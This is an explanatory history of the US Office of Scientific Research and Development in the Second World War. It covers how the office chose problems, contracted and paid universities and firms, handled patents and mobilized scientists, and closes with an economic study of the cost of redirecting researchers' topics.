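# The Office of Scientific Research and Development in World War II: how it mobilized science, and its long-run effects

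## What OSRD was and how it began

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the United States government agency that directed and paid for civilian research on weapons and military medicine during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in June 1941 to take over and enlarge the work of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which he had approved a year before. OSRD closed in 1947. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, was the first head of NDRC and the only director of OSRD. The agency worked mainly by paying universities and companies, under contract, to have their scientists work on military problems. Those scientists developed microwave radar and the proximity fuze, a tiny radio set inside a shell that detonates it near its target. They also tested penicillin and antimalarial drugs, and did the early research on the atomic bomb before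 the Army's Manhattan Project took over the work.

People who call for a wartime effort against a modern problem, such as climate change or a pandemic, usually cite the Manhattan Project. The economists Gross and Sampat (*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, 2022) think OSRD is sometimes the better comparison, because it ran dozens of research programmes at once.

### American research before the war

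American universities did a small part of the country's research in 1940. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, estimated that industry spent $240 million on research that year, the federal government $69 million, and colleges and universities $31 million. Endowed research institutes spent another $4.5 million, less than in 1930. By these figures, the universities' share was about 9 per cent. Bush admitted that his definitions were arbitrary, but the share would still be small even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

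Before the war, as Gross and Sampat explain, the federal government funded hardly any research by people outside its employment, except in agriculture. The National Institute of Health, founded in 1930, had a small budget and spent most of it in its own laboratories. Academic medicine relied on private foundations, which gave block grants until the Depression made those too expensive and then switched to grants for particular researchers. Earlier attempts at large-scale federal support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy while taxpayers wanted an account of how their money was spent, and some academics were wary of any scheme that might give officials control of their work.

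The Army and Navy also had laboratories, but these were poorly suited to the purpose. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of OSRD, explains that government pay and working conditions attracted few outstanding scientists, and that any war would swamp the service laboratories with routine testing. The services also tended to put research under the officers who bought weapons. Bush told a House committee in 1945 that the two jobs were incompatible, because buyers want standard equipment on schedule and new devices disrupt the schedule. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had chartered in 1863 to advise the government, did so without pay and only when a department asked. Its offshoot, the National Research Council, had committees on many subjects but no money for experiments.

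The one better model was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which Congress had set up in 1915 to study the problems of flight. It had its own wind tunnels and staff, it placed a few contracts with universities, and the heads of the Army and Navy air forces sat on it beside civilians. Bush joined NACA in 1938 and became its chairman a year later.

### The proposal to Roosevelt

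By then Bush had left the vice-presidency of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to become president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. After war broke out in Europe, he began to talk with colleagues about an organization that would do for other weapons what NACA did for aircraft. These colleagues included Karl Compton, the president of MIT; James Conant, the president of Harvard; and Frank Jewett, who ran both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. In May 1940, according to Baxter, NACA's secretary drafted a bill for Bush that would have created the new committee.

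Bush did not need the Act, because the President could create the committee on his own authority and pay for it from funds that Congress was about to put at his disposal. The German advance through France that spring convinced the group that the United States might soon be at war and was badly short of modern weapons, though the war still seemed distant to most Americans. On 12 June Bush took a one-page proposal to Roosevelt, who approved it and signed the letters of appointment three days later. To save time, Bush recruited members by telephone. Conant asked only whether the committee was real and whether Bush would head it. NDRC formally came into existence on 27 June.

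Bush's committee was to take over little existing work. It would stay out of aeronautics and supplement Army and Navy research without replacing it, a point he stressed when he visited the service chiefs. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, expected urgent purchasing work to overwhelm the Army's own laboratories, and offered to transfer projects and funds to the committee.

The new committee had eight members and no other staff. The members were Bush, Compton, Conant and Jewett; Richard Tolman, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech); Conway Coe, the Commissioner of Patents; and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. At the first meeting, on 2 July, they divided the work by subject. Tolman took armour and ordnance; Conant took bombs, fuels and chemical problems; Jewett took communications and transport; Compton took detection and instruments;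 and Coe took patents. A separate committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, dealt with uranium. The members also decided to contract research out instead of building government laboratories, which was a radical step at the time.

At a breakfast that June, Bush suggested that the committee might spend $5 million in its first year, and some of those present thought the figure very high. By 8 July he was asking for $10 million, and he got $6.5 million.

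### From NDRC to OSRD

Within a year NDRC had placed more than 200 contracts, and three gaps had become clear. The committee could pay for research but not for the engineering that turns a laboratory device into something a factory can make. It had no good way to co-ordinate its work with that of the services and NACA. It also did nothing about medicine, although disease had killed more servicemen than battle wounds in nearly every earlier American war.

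Roosevelt dealt with all three on 28 June 1941 in *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941). The order placed OSRD inside the Executive Office of the President under a single director, and made it responsible for developing weapons as well as studying them, reviewing the research of other agencies, and supporting work on military medicine. Congress would now fund it by regular appropriation. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush had lobbied hard for this arrangement, which let him report directly to the President and invoke the prestige of the White House with other departments. Conant took over NDRC, which became one branch of OSRD and could no longer act by itself. Its job under the order was to "advise and assist" the director.

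The other branch, the Committee on Medical Research (CMR), was new. The President appointed four of its seven members, including the chairman, A. N. Richards, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania. The other three came from the medical staffs of the Army, the Navy and the Public Health Service. Bush had not wanted to take on medicine because he thought medical men were more prone to feuds than other people. He agreed only after he was assured that Roosevelt would back him in quarrels with other agencies. CMR built on medical committees that the National Research Council had already formed in expectation of war. Those committees had never had a budget, and CMR now paid them to help set priorities and judge proposals.

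The order also created an Advisory Council to keep the government's research bodies in touch with one another. Bush chaired it, and the heads of NACA, NDRC and CMR sat on it with one representative each from the Army and the Navy. OSRD added other offices as its work spread. A Liaison Office handled the exchange of information with Britain and other allies, a Scientific Personnel Office dealt with matters such as draft deferments, and an Engineering and Transition Office helped move devices from the laboratory into production. The Office of Field Service sent staff to the armed forces to study problems in the field and help troops learn to use OSRD equipment in combat.

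None of these offices gave scientists a say in strategy. Conant raised the matter with Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins days after Pearl Harbor. In May 1942 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set up a Joint Committee on New Weapons and Equipment, chaired by Bush. It met 59 times, and its radar subcommittee was the country's main radar planning group for at least a year and a half. Baxter considers the committee only a partial solution because it never dealt directly with the officers who drew up the war plans.

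Most of the actual decisions about research began lower down, in NDRC's divisions. By the end of 1942 these had multiplied from five to eighteen, along with two panels and two special sections, and a nineteenth division came later. Each had a civilian scientist as chief, split its subject among smaller sections and ran with a good deal of independence. Their sizes differed enormously, as the value of the contracts that OSRD authorized for some of the larger programmes makes clear:

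| Programme | Contracts authorized | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Radar (Division 14) | $104.5 million | from January 1943 |
| Rocket Ordnance (Division 3) | $85.2 million | from January 1943 |
| Subsurface Warfare (Division 6) | $33.9 million | from January 1943 |
| Proximity Fuzes (Section T) | $26.4 million | from June 1940 |
| Radio Coordination (Division 15) | $26.3 million | from January 1943 |
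| All medical research (CMR) | $24.7 million | 1941 to 1947 |
| Atomic Fission (Section S-1) | $18.1 million | June 1940 to September 1943 |

Most of the radar money went to MIT and most of the rocket money to Caltech, each of which ran a large central laboratory. The table covers different periods for different divisions, so it understates those whose figures start in 1943. Atomic fission ranks low because the Army took over the programme before the expensive part began.

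### How large it grew and what it produced

OSRD grew from eight founding members to a peak of 850 full-time paid employees and about 1,500 people in all. This was a small staff for the work it supervised. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the centre of the radar programme, alone employed more than 4,000 people. Bush ran OSRD from the Carnegie Institution's headquarters in Washington, where, according to Carnegie Science, partitions divided the rotunda into office cubicles and the boardroom became his office.

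OSRD and its predecessor spent $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the middle of 1946 the total had passed $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. Bush estimated that the government spent $69 million on research in 1940. OSRD's six-year total was about eight times that figure, and its 1942–43 spending was about twice. Gross and Sampat describe a larger increase, of one to two orders of magnitude over what the whole government had previously invested in research, but Bush's estimates do not support it. The amount of federal money going to scientists outside the government was unprecedented.

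Gross and Sampat (2022) calculate in *Crisis Innovation* that medicine took less than 5 per cent of the budget. Money rarely limited any part of the work. The one scare came in July 1941, when Congress passed the annual appropriations late. MIT's trustees agreed to underwrite half a million dollars in salaries for key staff at the Radiation Laboratory, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. promised another half million of his own, but the federal money arrived soon afterwards. Baxter thought the number of capable scientists was the real limit in the long run.

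OSRD had more than 2,500 contracts in total. Gross and Sampat itemize about 2,200 of them: 1,500 from NDRC, 570 from CMR and roughly 100 for atomic fission.

OSRD's contractors produced nearly 8,000 inventions, about 3,000 patents, 2,500 scientific articles and more than 10,000 technical reports. Most of the patents came from weapons research, and most of the articles came from medical research, which received less than a twentieth of the money. Secrecy explains part of the difference, since weapons researchers could not publish freely during the war and OSRD passed its secret results to the armed services in reports. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of how much science NDRC's divisions did. Patent counts are just as poor a measure of CMR's work, because medical researchers of the time had strong norms against patenting.

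### Who wrote the history

Much of what is known about how OSRD worked comes from its own people. James Phinney Baxter, the president of Williams College, was its official historian, and his book won the Pulitzer Prize for history in 1947. Bush wrote forewords to the first edition and the 1968 paperback. Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, wrote the administrative history, Conant published his own account in 1947, and Bush's memoirs followed in 1970. Gross and Sampat rely on all of these as the most direct evidence available, but warn that the writers had policies to promote. Bush, for example, was urging the government to keep funding basic research in peacetime.

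The bias is clearest on rivalry. Baxter wrote that NDRC had been free of the jurisdictional disputes usual among new agencies in Washington. Later historians, whom Gross and Sampat follow, found that the Naval Research Laboratory treated NDRC as a competitor, and that Bush got his way by lobbying other Navy offices. OSRD's divisions also fought over projects that crossed their boundaries, such as the use of radar to aim guns, and Bush had to settle at least one of these disputes by decree. The tidier account still appears in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat 2021), which describes the other agencies as synchronized under OSRD's guidance, without competing or colliding.

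Baxter acknowledged that the military liaison officers on whom projects depended kept moving to other posts, and that the Army's Ordnance Department had little wish for NDRC's help with tanks. His overall verdict, that this was "the best system devised by any of the warring powers", needs more caution, because he was the agency's own historian and was writing within months of victory. The amounts of money and the names of the contractors are more reliable, because Gross and Sampat compiled them from the contract records in the National Archives.

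The same archives hold less flattering material. *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices* (Kline and Dexter, 2016) draws on them to describe projects such as Fantasia, a glowing balloon in the shape of a demon or a fox meant to terrify Japanese soldiers, and an exploding light bulb that could not hold enough explosive to do much harm. The book also traces the people who died on OSRD work, of whom the agency had acknowledged ten by the end of May 1943. Five scientists died in June 1942 when two Navy blimps collided off New Jersey during a test of underwater flares. Universities paid the scientists' salaries, so the law that compensated the families of federal employees did not cover theirs. Bush sent Congress a bill to compensate four of the families, and Roosevelt signed it in March 1944.

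## How OSRD chose problems and paid for research

NDRC took its first problems from the Army and Navy. By 20 June 1940, a week before the committee formally existed, the Army had handed over three lists of its own research projects, and the Navy supplied similar information. Compton then worked out which projects the government's laboratories were likely to cut back once they turned to production, and what research the services wanted but had not started. The committee used his survey to decide which research to take on. Later, ideas also came from NDRC's own scientists and from Allied governments.

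### From an idea to a decision

For a weapons project, a section within one of NDRC's divisions usually drew up a plan of action, named possible contractors, and estimated the cost and time needed. The full committee voted on these proposals at its weekly meeting and sent its recommendations to Bush, who made the final decision. Gross and Sampat report that a review could take less than a week, and that Bush could approve an urgent request immediately.

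An early example is the oxygen meter. At a meeting in Washington on 3 October 1940, members of Conant's chemistry division learned that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in airmen's breathing equipment. According to Baxter, Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist who had come for the meeting, spent several days considering which physical property distinguishes oxygen from other common gases. He settled on magnetism, because a magnet attracts oxygen but has almost no effect on most other gases. He designed an instrument on that principle, and Caltech developed it under an NDRC contract.

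Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began like this, in sections where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem from the field. He was praising a system he had designed, but the oxygen meter fits his description.

When nobody could tell which solution would work, OSRD often paid for work on several at once. It also ranked its projects, because there were not enough good scientists and materials for all of them. Radar, atomic fission and penicillin were near the top.

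In medical research, by contrast, CMR mostly waited for laboratories to propose projects, then sent the proposals to the National Research Council's Division of Medical Sciences. More than thirty committees of medical researchers reviewed them in consultation with Army and Navy medical officers, and the division gave each proposal a letter grade. CMR usually funded what the division recommended, and Bush gave the final approval. Government agencies had never before used peer review on this scale in medicine.

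The two branches' methods overlapped somewhat. If nobody proposed work on a problem that CMR considered important, its members approached suitable researchers themselves, and some members travelled to the front to learn what military doctors needed. Secrecy probably explains part of the difference between the branches. An outside physicist could hardly propose a solution to a secret military problem, whereas most doctors already knew about malaria and infected wounds.

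### Which problems qualified

OSRD was meant to help win the war already under way, which ruled out much good science. Before the war, people who worked on military technology generally assumed that a new weapon took at least four years to go from first idea to mass production, so basic research would probably finish too late. Conant argued that the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, also quote his later remark that advances in pure science "for the most part were suspended" until the war ended.

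The same test applied to the universities. Baxter stressed that the government was paying them for particular results, which it wanted quickly, and not to advance pure science or strengthen their own departments.

Conant's qualification "for the most part" matters because the Radiation Laboratory carried on some fundamental research throughout the war, and Baxter counted this among the reasons for the laboratory's success. In 1940 NDRC also paid for measurements of the basic constants of nuclear fission, although its leaders disagreed about whether the work had any military value.

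Bush also kept the agency out of some urgent problems. He interpreted "instrumentalities, methods and materials of war" narrowly, so he turned away general research on steelmaking, synthetic rubber and substitutes for tung oil, which manufacturers used in paints and varnishes. He supported the creation of a separate Office of Production Research and Development for such subjects. He welcomed the National Inventors' Council, which the Commerce Department set up in July 1940. The council sifted suggestions from the public and passed on the promising ones, which spared NDRC a job it had originally expected to do.

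### Choosing the contractors

To find out who could do the work, Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities in the summer of 1940 and asked about their staff and equipment. Conant followed up by asking fifty institutions with extensive research facilities to list only the fields in which they were exceptionally well qualified. By early August Bush's assistant Carroll Wilson had compiled the replies into a report that NDRC staff called "the Bible". After Pearl Harbor the agency surveyed industrial laboratories too, partly because a company that developed a device might later manufacture it.

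NDRC looked first for contractors who could do outstanding work quickly, which usually meant those who needed the fewest new staff and the least new equipment. For devices that might go into production, it tried to avoid areas where war orders had already used up the available labour. It spread the work around when it could, and considered cost last. It expected criticism for concentrating its money in a few places, but put speed first. It relied heavily on universities at the start because industry was about to receive enormous weapons orders.

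The original plan was to leave scientists in their own laboratories. Most scientists liked this, and so did university presidents who wanted to keep their staff together. The chemistry division moved fastest. On 29 August 1940 the committee approved contracts for chemical work with nineteen institutions, and by the start of the September term research was under way across the country. The University of Nebraska, for example, prepared arsenic compounds for chemical warfare because one of its professors had done the most important recent American work on them.

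As the programme grew, the chemists found it harder to meet, or even to keep up with one another's results. Even an eminent organic chemist had mastered only a small part of the subject, and could get help much faster from a colleague down the corridor than from one in another state. After resisting the idea for many months, the division set up sizable central laboratories at several universities, including Illinois, Chicago and Northwestern.

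Radar and rocket research needed central laboratories from the start because both required airfields, and rocket research also required firing ranges and places to handle large quantities of explosive. OSRD generally spread its contracts widely when a field consisted of many separate problems, as medicine and much of chemistry did, and concentrated them when the goal was a complete new system.

Universities contributed to central laboratories in different ways. Johns Hopkins supplied only the space and management for its laboratory at Silver Spring, Maryland. More often, the university also provided some of the scientists. Caltech went much further and manufactured thousands of rocket motors.

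### The research contract

The government was used to buying things it could describe in advance. In a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore, quoted in Owens (1994), *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Bush explained why a research contract could not work that way. Neither side knew what the research would find or cost, he wrote, so the contract could not include specifications or restrict the methods, and the government could not seek competitive bids. The contractor fulfilled the contract by applying his skill to the problem and reporting the results, and was paid whether or not he solved it.

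The working clause in an OSRD contract was short. The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date. The clause described the objective in general terms and left the method to the scientists. Contracts typically ran for about six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. This arrangement gave researchers considerable day-to-day freedom but let OSRD drop an unpromising project at the next renewal.

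Some officials would have preferred grants, which left researchers free to choose the problem as well as the method. The Public Health Service fought Bush for control of medical research during the war, and its National Institutes of Health went back largely to grants afterwards. Owens thinks that Bush's contracts let him mobilize private laboratories quickly but did serious long-term harm. They encouraged an uncontrolled spread of arrangements between government and private institutions, which undermined the civilian oversight he wanted after the war.

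Contractors usually started before they had a formal contract, under a letter of intent in which OSRD authorized the work and promised a contract. The contract itself could take months. Pauling discussed the idea for his second oxygen meter, for use with a Navy breathing apparatus that recycled exhaled air, in a letter of 18 June 1941, and Bush authorized the work on 25 July. On 17 February 1942, Pauling (1942) told OSRD's executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, that the $4,250 contract had still not arrived, although the planned work was three-quarters finished. He asked for the money without a fixed division between salaries, wages and supplies. He also asked to keep the old project number so that he could go on using materials he had bought with a wartime priority certificate.

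Baxter emphasized how quickly OSRD could make a contract, since either Bush or Stewart was always available to decide, while a large department might need two weeks to collect approvals. Most contracts may well have been made that quickly, but Pauling's took about five weeks to authorize and nearly seven months more to complete. In his case, OSRD saved time by letting the work begin without a contract.

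### Paying the overheads

OSRD's principle was that contractors should neither gain nor lose money. Paying only for salaries and materials would have left them with a loss, because a laboratory also needs heating, buildings and administrators. OSRD therefore added an allowance for overheads, which was new in federal research. It paid universities an extra 50 per cent of the salaries on a contract and firms an extra 100 per cent. According to *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, from the think tank IFP, firms got the higher rate because the government expected them to pay taxes.

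A flat overhead rate was quick to apply but inaccurate. A university with many contracts did not need to double its administrative staff each time its research doubled, so OSRD later reduced the percentage as an institution's contracts increased. It also began paying industrial contractors the actual overheads shown in their accounts. After the war, OSRD's accountants reviewed the largest contractors and found that about half had received too much, a tenth had received too little, and the rest had broken even.

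These payments set a precedent that the government did not follow consistently. According to a Congressional Research Service history summarized by the American Institute of Physics (AIP 1994), some agencies stopped paying overheads after the war, and others expected universities to bear part of the cost. Those agencies argued that research was a normal part of a university's work and that universities gained prestige and facilities from federal projects.

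### The dispute over patents

NDRC's first contracts gave the government sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who should own the rights, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several firms refused to sign them.

Stewart later explained why. NDRC was asking companies to take their best people off company work and lend them to the government at cost. Many of the proposed projects were close to work on which a company had already spent years and a lot of money, and some involved only small changes to its existing inventions. Under the first clause, the government could take the patent, license it to a competitor and refuse a licence to the company that had made the invention.

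After long negotiations, NDRC wrote a second clause, which staff called the "long form", and kept a version of the original as the "short form". The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that built the atomic bomb, reproduced both clauses in its official history. The main differences were as follows.

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to seek a patent | The contractor first; the government may file if the contractor does not | The government's contracting officer |
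| Who owns the patent | Whichever of the two files | Whoever the contracting officer chooses, normally the government |
| What the government gets | A permanent free licence for military and national defence purposes, or ownership if it files | Normally full ownership |
| What the contractor gets | Ownership, or a free licence if the government files | Only the rights that the contracting officer allows |
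| Usual contractors | Industrial firms | Large university laboratories, medical researchers and, from 1942, atomic researchers |

The long form also addressed firms' worry about their earlier work. The free licence did not cover relevant inventions a company had developed before the contract. The government had an option to use these, but had to negotiate reasonable terms and pay royalties. In return, the company had to report, before the final settlement, everything it invented under the contract. NDRC tried and failed to extend the free licence to all government purposes, so a civilian agency that wanted to use such an invention still had to reach an agreement with the owner.

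Some New Deal Democrats disliked giving private companies patents on publicly funded research because they feared it would concentrate economic power. Bush replied that OSRD needed the companies and that the free licence was enough for the war. The firms' refusal to sign the first contracts supports his first point. But the free licence did nothing to stop large firms from strengthening their position in civilian markets, which was what the critics feared.

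The short form caused less trouble because OSRD used it at the big university laboratories, where the government was supplying much of the equipment, staff and technical information, and in medical research, where researchers seldom sought patents anyway. The contracting officer could also leave the rights with a contractor if an invention clearly came from the contractor's own expertise. CMR occasionally changed its terms to attract a company it needed, most notably for penicillin.

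Atomic research began under the long form. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as possible, and they began renegotiating the contracts so that the short form applied from the day each one had started. They had still not finished in December 1946. OSRD also had a strict rule for its own technical staff, confirmed in a circular of September 1943, that they should assign to the government any inventions they made in the course of their duties. The staff saw the work of many companies, which had to trust that OSRD's advisers were not looking for ideas to patent.

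The two clauses did not settle every patent dispute. Owens suggests that OSRD's most serious one was with Raytheon, an electronics company that worked on radar. In November 1947, when OSRD's staff had shrunk to fourteen, patent matters still kept it from closing 260 contracts.

### From the laboratory to the front

The Army or Navy, or both, assigned at least one liaison officer to each project. These officers told the scientists what the services needed, arranged field tests and helped prepare devices for manufacture. Without this help, a civilian could easily lose track of which office was responsible for what. For example, the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics was responsible for gun turrets on aircraft, while its Bureau of Ordnance supplied the gunsights. Scientists also needed permission to borrow equipment for experiments, such as an aeroplane, a destroyer or a submarine.

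Baxter found that a liaison officer's success depended on how well he knew the work and how long he stayed. Many did not stay long, even at the highest level, where nine officers in succession represented the Army on NDRC. The Navy had less turnover. Captain Lybrand Smith held its seat from August 1941 to March 1945, and Rear Admiral Julius Furer coordinated its research from December 1941 to May 1945. OSRD dealt with the services at several levels, so one officer's departure did not cut a project off completely, but the agency never solved the turnover problem.

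Rivalries also slowed the work. OSRD's quarrels with the Naval Research Laboratory and among its own divisions were part of a wider competition among government research groups for materials and especially for staff. One dispute between divisions ended in a joint venture instead of a decree from Bush. Owens cites the historian Montgomery Meigs, whose work on anti-submarine warfare describes how antagonism between naval officers and civilian experts delayed progress against the U-boats.

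Secrecy made co-operation harder still. NDRC's people could receive classified information only if they needed it for their duties, although related divisions sometimes shared members. CMR could share information more freely. It held meetings for its researchers, circulated progress reports that were not confidential, and used them to decide which projects to push ahead and which to stop.

Once a device worked in the laboratory, OSRD's Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer to build enough copies for a field test. One radar set might be enough, but a rocket test could require thousands of rounds. The office had to make sure that the factory's version performed as well as the prototype, that materials were available despite wartime shortages, and that production could expand if the test succeeded. CMR had to test its treatments on people. Some of its contractors tested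 them on prisoners and patients in institutions, in ways that would not be allowed today, and the armed services arranged trials on soldiers.

Early field tests of weapons often went wrong because soldiers and sailors designed their own trials, misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions. OSRD began sending scientists along with the devices, which became the first job of its Office of Field Service. The scientists who stayed with the troops tried to keep units from giving up on a device that had failed the first time because of a fault or misuse. They also had to discourage units from relying on a successful device for jobs it could not do.

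## How scientists were moved to war work

The scientists OSRD wanted already had jobs and research of their own. A contract could pay them to change subject, but they had to agree, and many did so before the United States was at war. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, the agency's research had involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, according to Stewart's *Organizing Scientific Research for War* (1948). Gross and Sampat report that Stewart took his list of top scientists from the directory *American Men of Science*, which starred the people their colleagues rated most highly, so "top" probably means starred.

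Gross and Sampat do not define "involved", and scientists worked for OSRD in very different ways. Some worked full time in its central laboratories. Others ran a contract from their own university, sat on a section that met occasionally, or gave advice. If Stewart counted everyone with a formal connection, a professor who attended a monthly meeting counted as much as one who had moved to MIT. The figures are best read as the share of leading scientists who had some connection with the agency, not the share who had given up their own work. OSRD certainly made these connections early. By the end of June 1941, it and NDRC had spent only about 1 per cent of their eventual total.

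By the spring of 1942 the effect on ordinary science was easy to see. According to Time's *Science Hush Hushed*, physicists read only 50 papers at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore, where they usually read 150 or more. The American Chemical Society left explosives, plastics and rubber out of its programme. Some of this was due to secrecy, because scientists were still doing research they could no longer describe. The magazine also reported that exploration of the atom had "come to a stop", but OSRD was secretly funding a good deal of it. Other work really did stop. The builders of the giant telescope on Mount Palomar postponed its completion until after the war because their technicians had gone to military jobs.

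### Finding the people

Gross and Sampat point out that Roosevelt's order of June 1941 made OSRD the centre for mobilizing the country's scientific personnel. The order did not give Bush the power to make anyone take a job, so his staff had to find suitable people and persuade them.

The 1940 survey of universities showed where the people and equipment were, and OSRD's business office kept the list up to date as it heard of new laboratories. The later survey of industry dealt with companies that needed their researchers for their own war orders. For example, one aluminium producer listed 241 research staff, including 55 chemists and 2 physicists, in a directory of industrial laboratories that the National Academies hold. It offered to release people for urgent war projects only "to a limited extent".

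NDRC recruited its senior staff mainly from its members' acquaintances. This was quick because Bush, Compton, Conant and Jewett already knew most of the people they wanted and didn't need to spend long checking each candidate's ability. Many of the scientists they chose had never done applied research, let alone managed it, so an eminent physicist who joined a division might have to learn a new subject and a new kind of work at the same time.

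The government also set up the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel in the summer of 1940. Its staff sent questionnaires to members of professional societies and put the answers on punched cards, which they could sort by skill when an agency needed people. The roster probably mattered more to agencies that needed large numbers of qualified staff than to OSRD's first recruiters, who were looking for a few hundred outstanding people and often already knew whom they wanted.

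OSRD competed with other government research groups for scientists, but it brought most of the new civilian research under one director. In his introduction to Baxter's history, Bush contrasted this with Britain, which had divided the work among many groups and paid for much of it through the military, though he thought the British had made their system work.

### Leave, pay and the draft

Most scientists could do war work without resigning their posts. Those who worked on a contract at their own university stayed on its payroll, and OSRD reimbursed the university. Many who helped run the agency also kept their posts. A scientist who moved to a central laboratory usually took leave from his university and was paid by the institution that ran the laboratory. Leave made the move easier for both scientist and university, because he had a post to return to and the university could hope to get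 him back.

The central laboratories relocated the most people. As the Radiation Laboratory grew, it could not fill its posts with professors alone, so it hired many younger people. Professors often brought current and former students, who were already used to working with them. I. I. Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, joined the laboratory in 1940, as did Norman Ramsey, who had just finished his doctorate under Rabi. The universities lost both their teachers and the students those teachers would have trained.

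Conscription made young scientists hard to keep. The government began drafting men in the autumn of 1940 and eventually conscripted more than ten million. Local draft boards decided which men's civilian work was important enough to excuse them from service, but the boards could not easily judge secret projects. OSRD's Scientific Personnel Office argued for deferments for the agency's employees and its contractors' staff. It also managed people whom OSRD shared with other parts of the government.

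Deferment may also have helped recruitment, since an agency in Washington would argue for deferring a young physicist who joined a war laboratory but not one who stayed with his own research. It is unclear how many men joined for that reason. Many scientists still served in the forces, and after the war the Army studied them with the help of 31 scientific societies and published the results as *Scientists in Uniform, World War II* (1948).

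### How far they moved

Some scientists, such as the Nebraska chemists who worked on arsenic compounds, hardly changed subject. Linus Pauling had not built oxygen meters before, but he already understood the magnetism they relied on. In medicine, CMR moved researchers from peacetime problems to military ones. But because these researchers mostly proposed their own projects, they could choose how far to move from their earlier work.

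Physicists moved furthest from their peacetime subjects, but those who went from nuclear physics to microwave electronics could use much of the same technique. Many of those who built radar at MIT had been nuclear physicists, including the laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, who had built a cyclotron at the University of Rochester. A cyclotron accelerates particles in a vacuum chamber with a powerful high-frequency electric field, so the people who built one had to be good at generating radio power and making unreliable equipment work. Early in the European war, Time had written that physicists who could split atoms had "special tricks with apparatus" that military technologists could use.

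### Why they agreed

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's account of the atomic project, Smyth recalled that at the start of 1939 American-born nuclear physicists were so unused to thinking of their science as a weapon that they hardly realized what needed doing. A small group of foreign-born physicists around Leo Szilard made most of the early attempts to restrict publication and get government support. In an article published by Caltech, Jewett blamed the country's wish to stay out of the war for a delay of more than a year in mobilizing its scientists.

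Germany's victory in France changed many minds. By October 1941, most of the leading physicists had joined the war effort, although few Americans were facing battle. They were probably responding to the danger from Germany and to a personal request from someone they respected. Conant later explained the scientists' effort by saying that people "outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle". This explanation better fits the years after Pearl Harbor, when millions of men were in uniform and almost every scientist had a friend or relative among them.

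OSRD also made it easier for institutions to take part by paying universities' overheads and giving industrial firms the first right to patents. Prestige may have helped as well. A newspaper report of the time, *Scientists at Work On Defense Tasks*, described famous scientists working in secret alongside the rank and file, with physicists, chemists and engineers from outside the government in the positions of greatest responsibility.

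Peacetime research also became less attractive every month. By 1942 a physicist who wanted to continue it might find that his technicians, colleagues and students had gone. OSRD did not need to offer scientists large salaries, and it had little room to do so under its rule that contractors should neither gain nor lose financially.

### What it costs to redirect scientists in peacetime

In peacetime, changing what scientists work on is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimated the cost from the behaviour of American biomedical researchers. Most grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) go to projects that researchers propose, but NIH also sets money aside for particular topics and issues calls for applications. Myers looked at who answered these calls and how far each call was from the person's earlier work.

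He measured distance with the method that the medical database PubMed uses to suggest related articles. The method gives each topic in a document a weight, which is larger if the topic comes up often in that document and smaller if it is common in the literature as a whole. To compare two documents, it multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the results. Two papers that both discuss a rare virus at length therefore score much higher than two that both mention cancer.

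Myers matched about 140,000 potential applicants with the calls, producing 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one call. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Both money and similarity raised the odds, but similarity mattered much more. In the versions of his model that measure both in standard deviations and allow for the expected number of competitors, one standard deviation of extra similarity raised the chance of applying by 15 to 24 in 10,000, compared with 4 to 5 in 10,000 for money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

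Dividing the effect of money by the effect of similarity gives the exchange rate between them, the "elasticity" of the title. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

That pays for a small change in research topic. Myers gave the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Increasingly distant projects include a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to track genetic changes in viruses. An outsider would see all three as the same field. Part of the cost of switching is equipment, since a single laboratory instrument can cost more than $100,000. Researchers who switch also lose the use of specialized knowledge,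 and many prefer their own subject.

The estimate could be too high or too low, because NIH did not choose its topics at random. Its staff told Myers that they often used calls to fill gaps where NIH had few active grants. If NIH put more money behind unpopular subjects, part of the apparent price of distance is really the price of an unattractive topic. Pressure from Congress may make the estimate too low, because lobbying tends to favour diseases with better scientific prospects.

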